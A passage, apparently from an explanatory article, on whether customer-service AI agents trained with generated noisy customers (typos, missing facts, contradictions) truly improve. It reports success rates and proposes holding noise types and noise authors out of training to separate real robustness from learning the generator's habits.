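Some details suggest that the agents learned more than the generator's patterns. A Qwen model played the customer during training and GPT-4.1 did in the test, so the gains don't depend on a single simulator. The researchers also examined 23 noisy shop tasks that the trained agent solved and the untrained model failed. In 78% of them, the untrained model had collected all the information it needed but never took the final action, such as processing a return. Staying focused on the task should also help with unfamiliar noise. But the researchers compared the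 trained agent with the untrained model, so training without noise might have fixed many of the same failures.

Adding noise to every training run made the smaller model worse at delivery tasks than clean training did. The model solved 13.3% of noisy tasks, compared with 16.0% after clean training and 21.5% after mixed training. On clean tasks, it solved 14.8%, compared with 21.3% after clean training.

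The Persona Policies experiment came closer to testing an agent on unseen noise. Its agent trained with one team's personas and was tested on another team's difficult traits, but the gain from the evolved personas was small.

An insurer that trains its own agent can tell these explanations apart by keeping some types of noise out of training. For example, it could train on typos and missing facts but not contradictions, then have a different model or its own clerks write part of the test.

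| Noise in the test | Who wrote it | What an improvement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and missing facts | The model that wrote the training noise | The agent handles them better, or it has learned that model's habits |
| Typos and missing facts | Clerks or a different model | The agent handles these kinds of noise better |
| Contradictions | The model that wrote the training noise | The agent is more careful in general, or it recognises that model's style |
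| Contradictions | Clerks or a different model | The agent is more careful in general |

The insurer should compare the noise-trained agent with one that had the same amount of clean training, and keep some real inquiries that neither the agent nor the noise generator has seen. If the gain disappears when clerks write the noise, the agent has probably learned patterns specific to the generator, and its score on the original test will overestimate how well it handles real customers.
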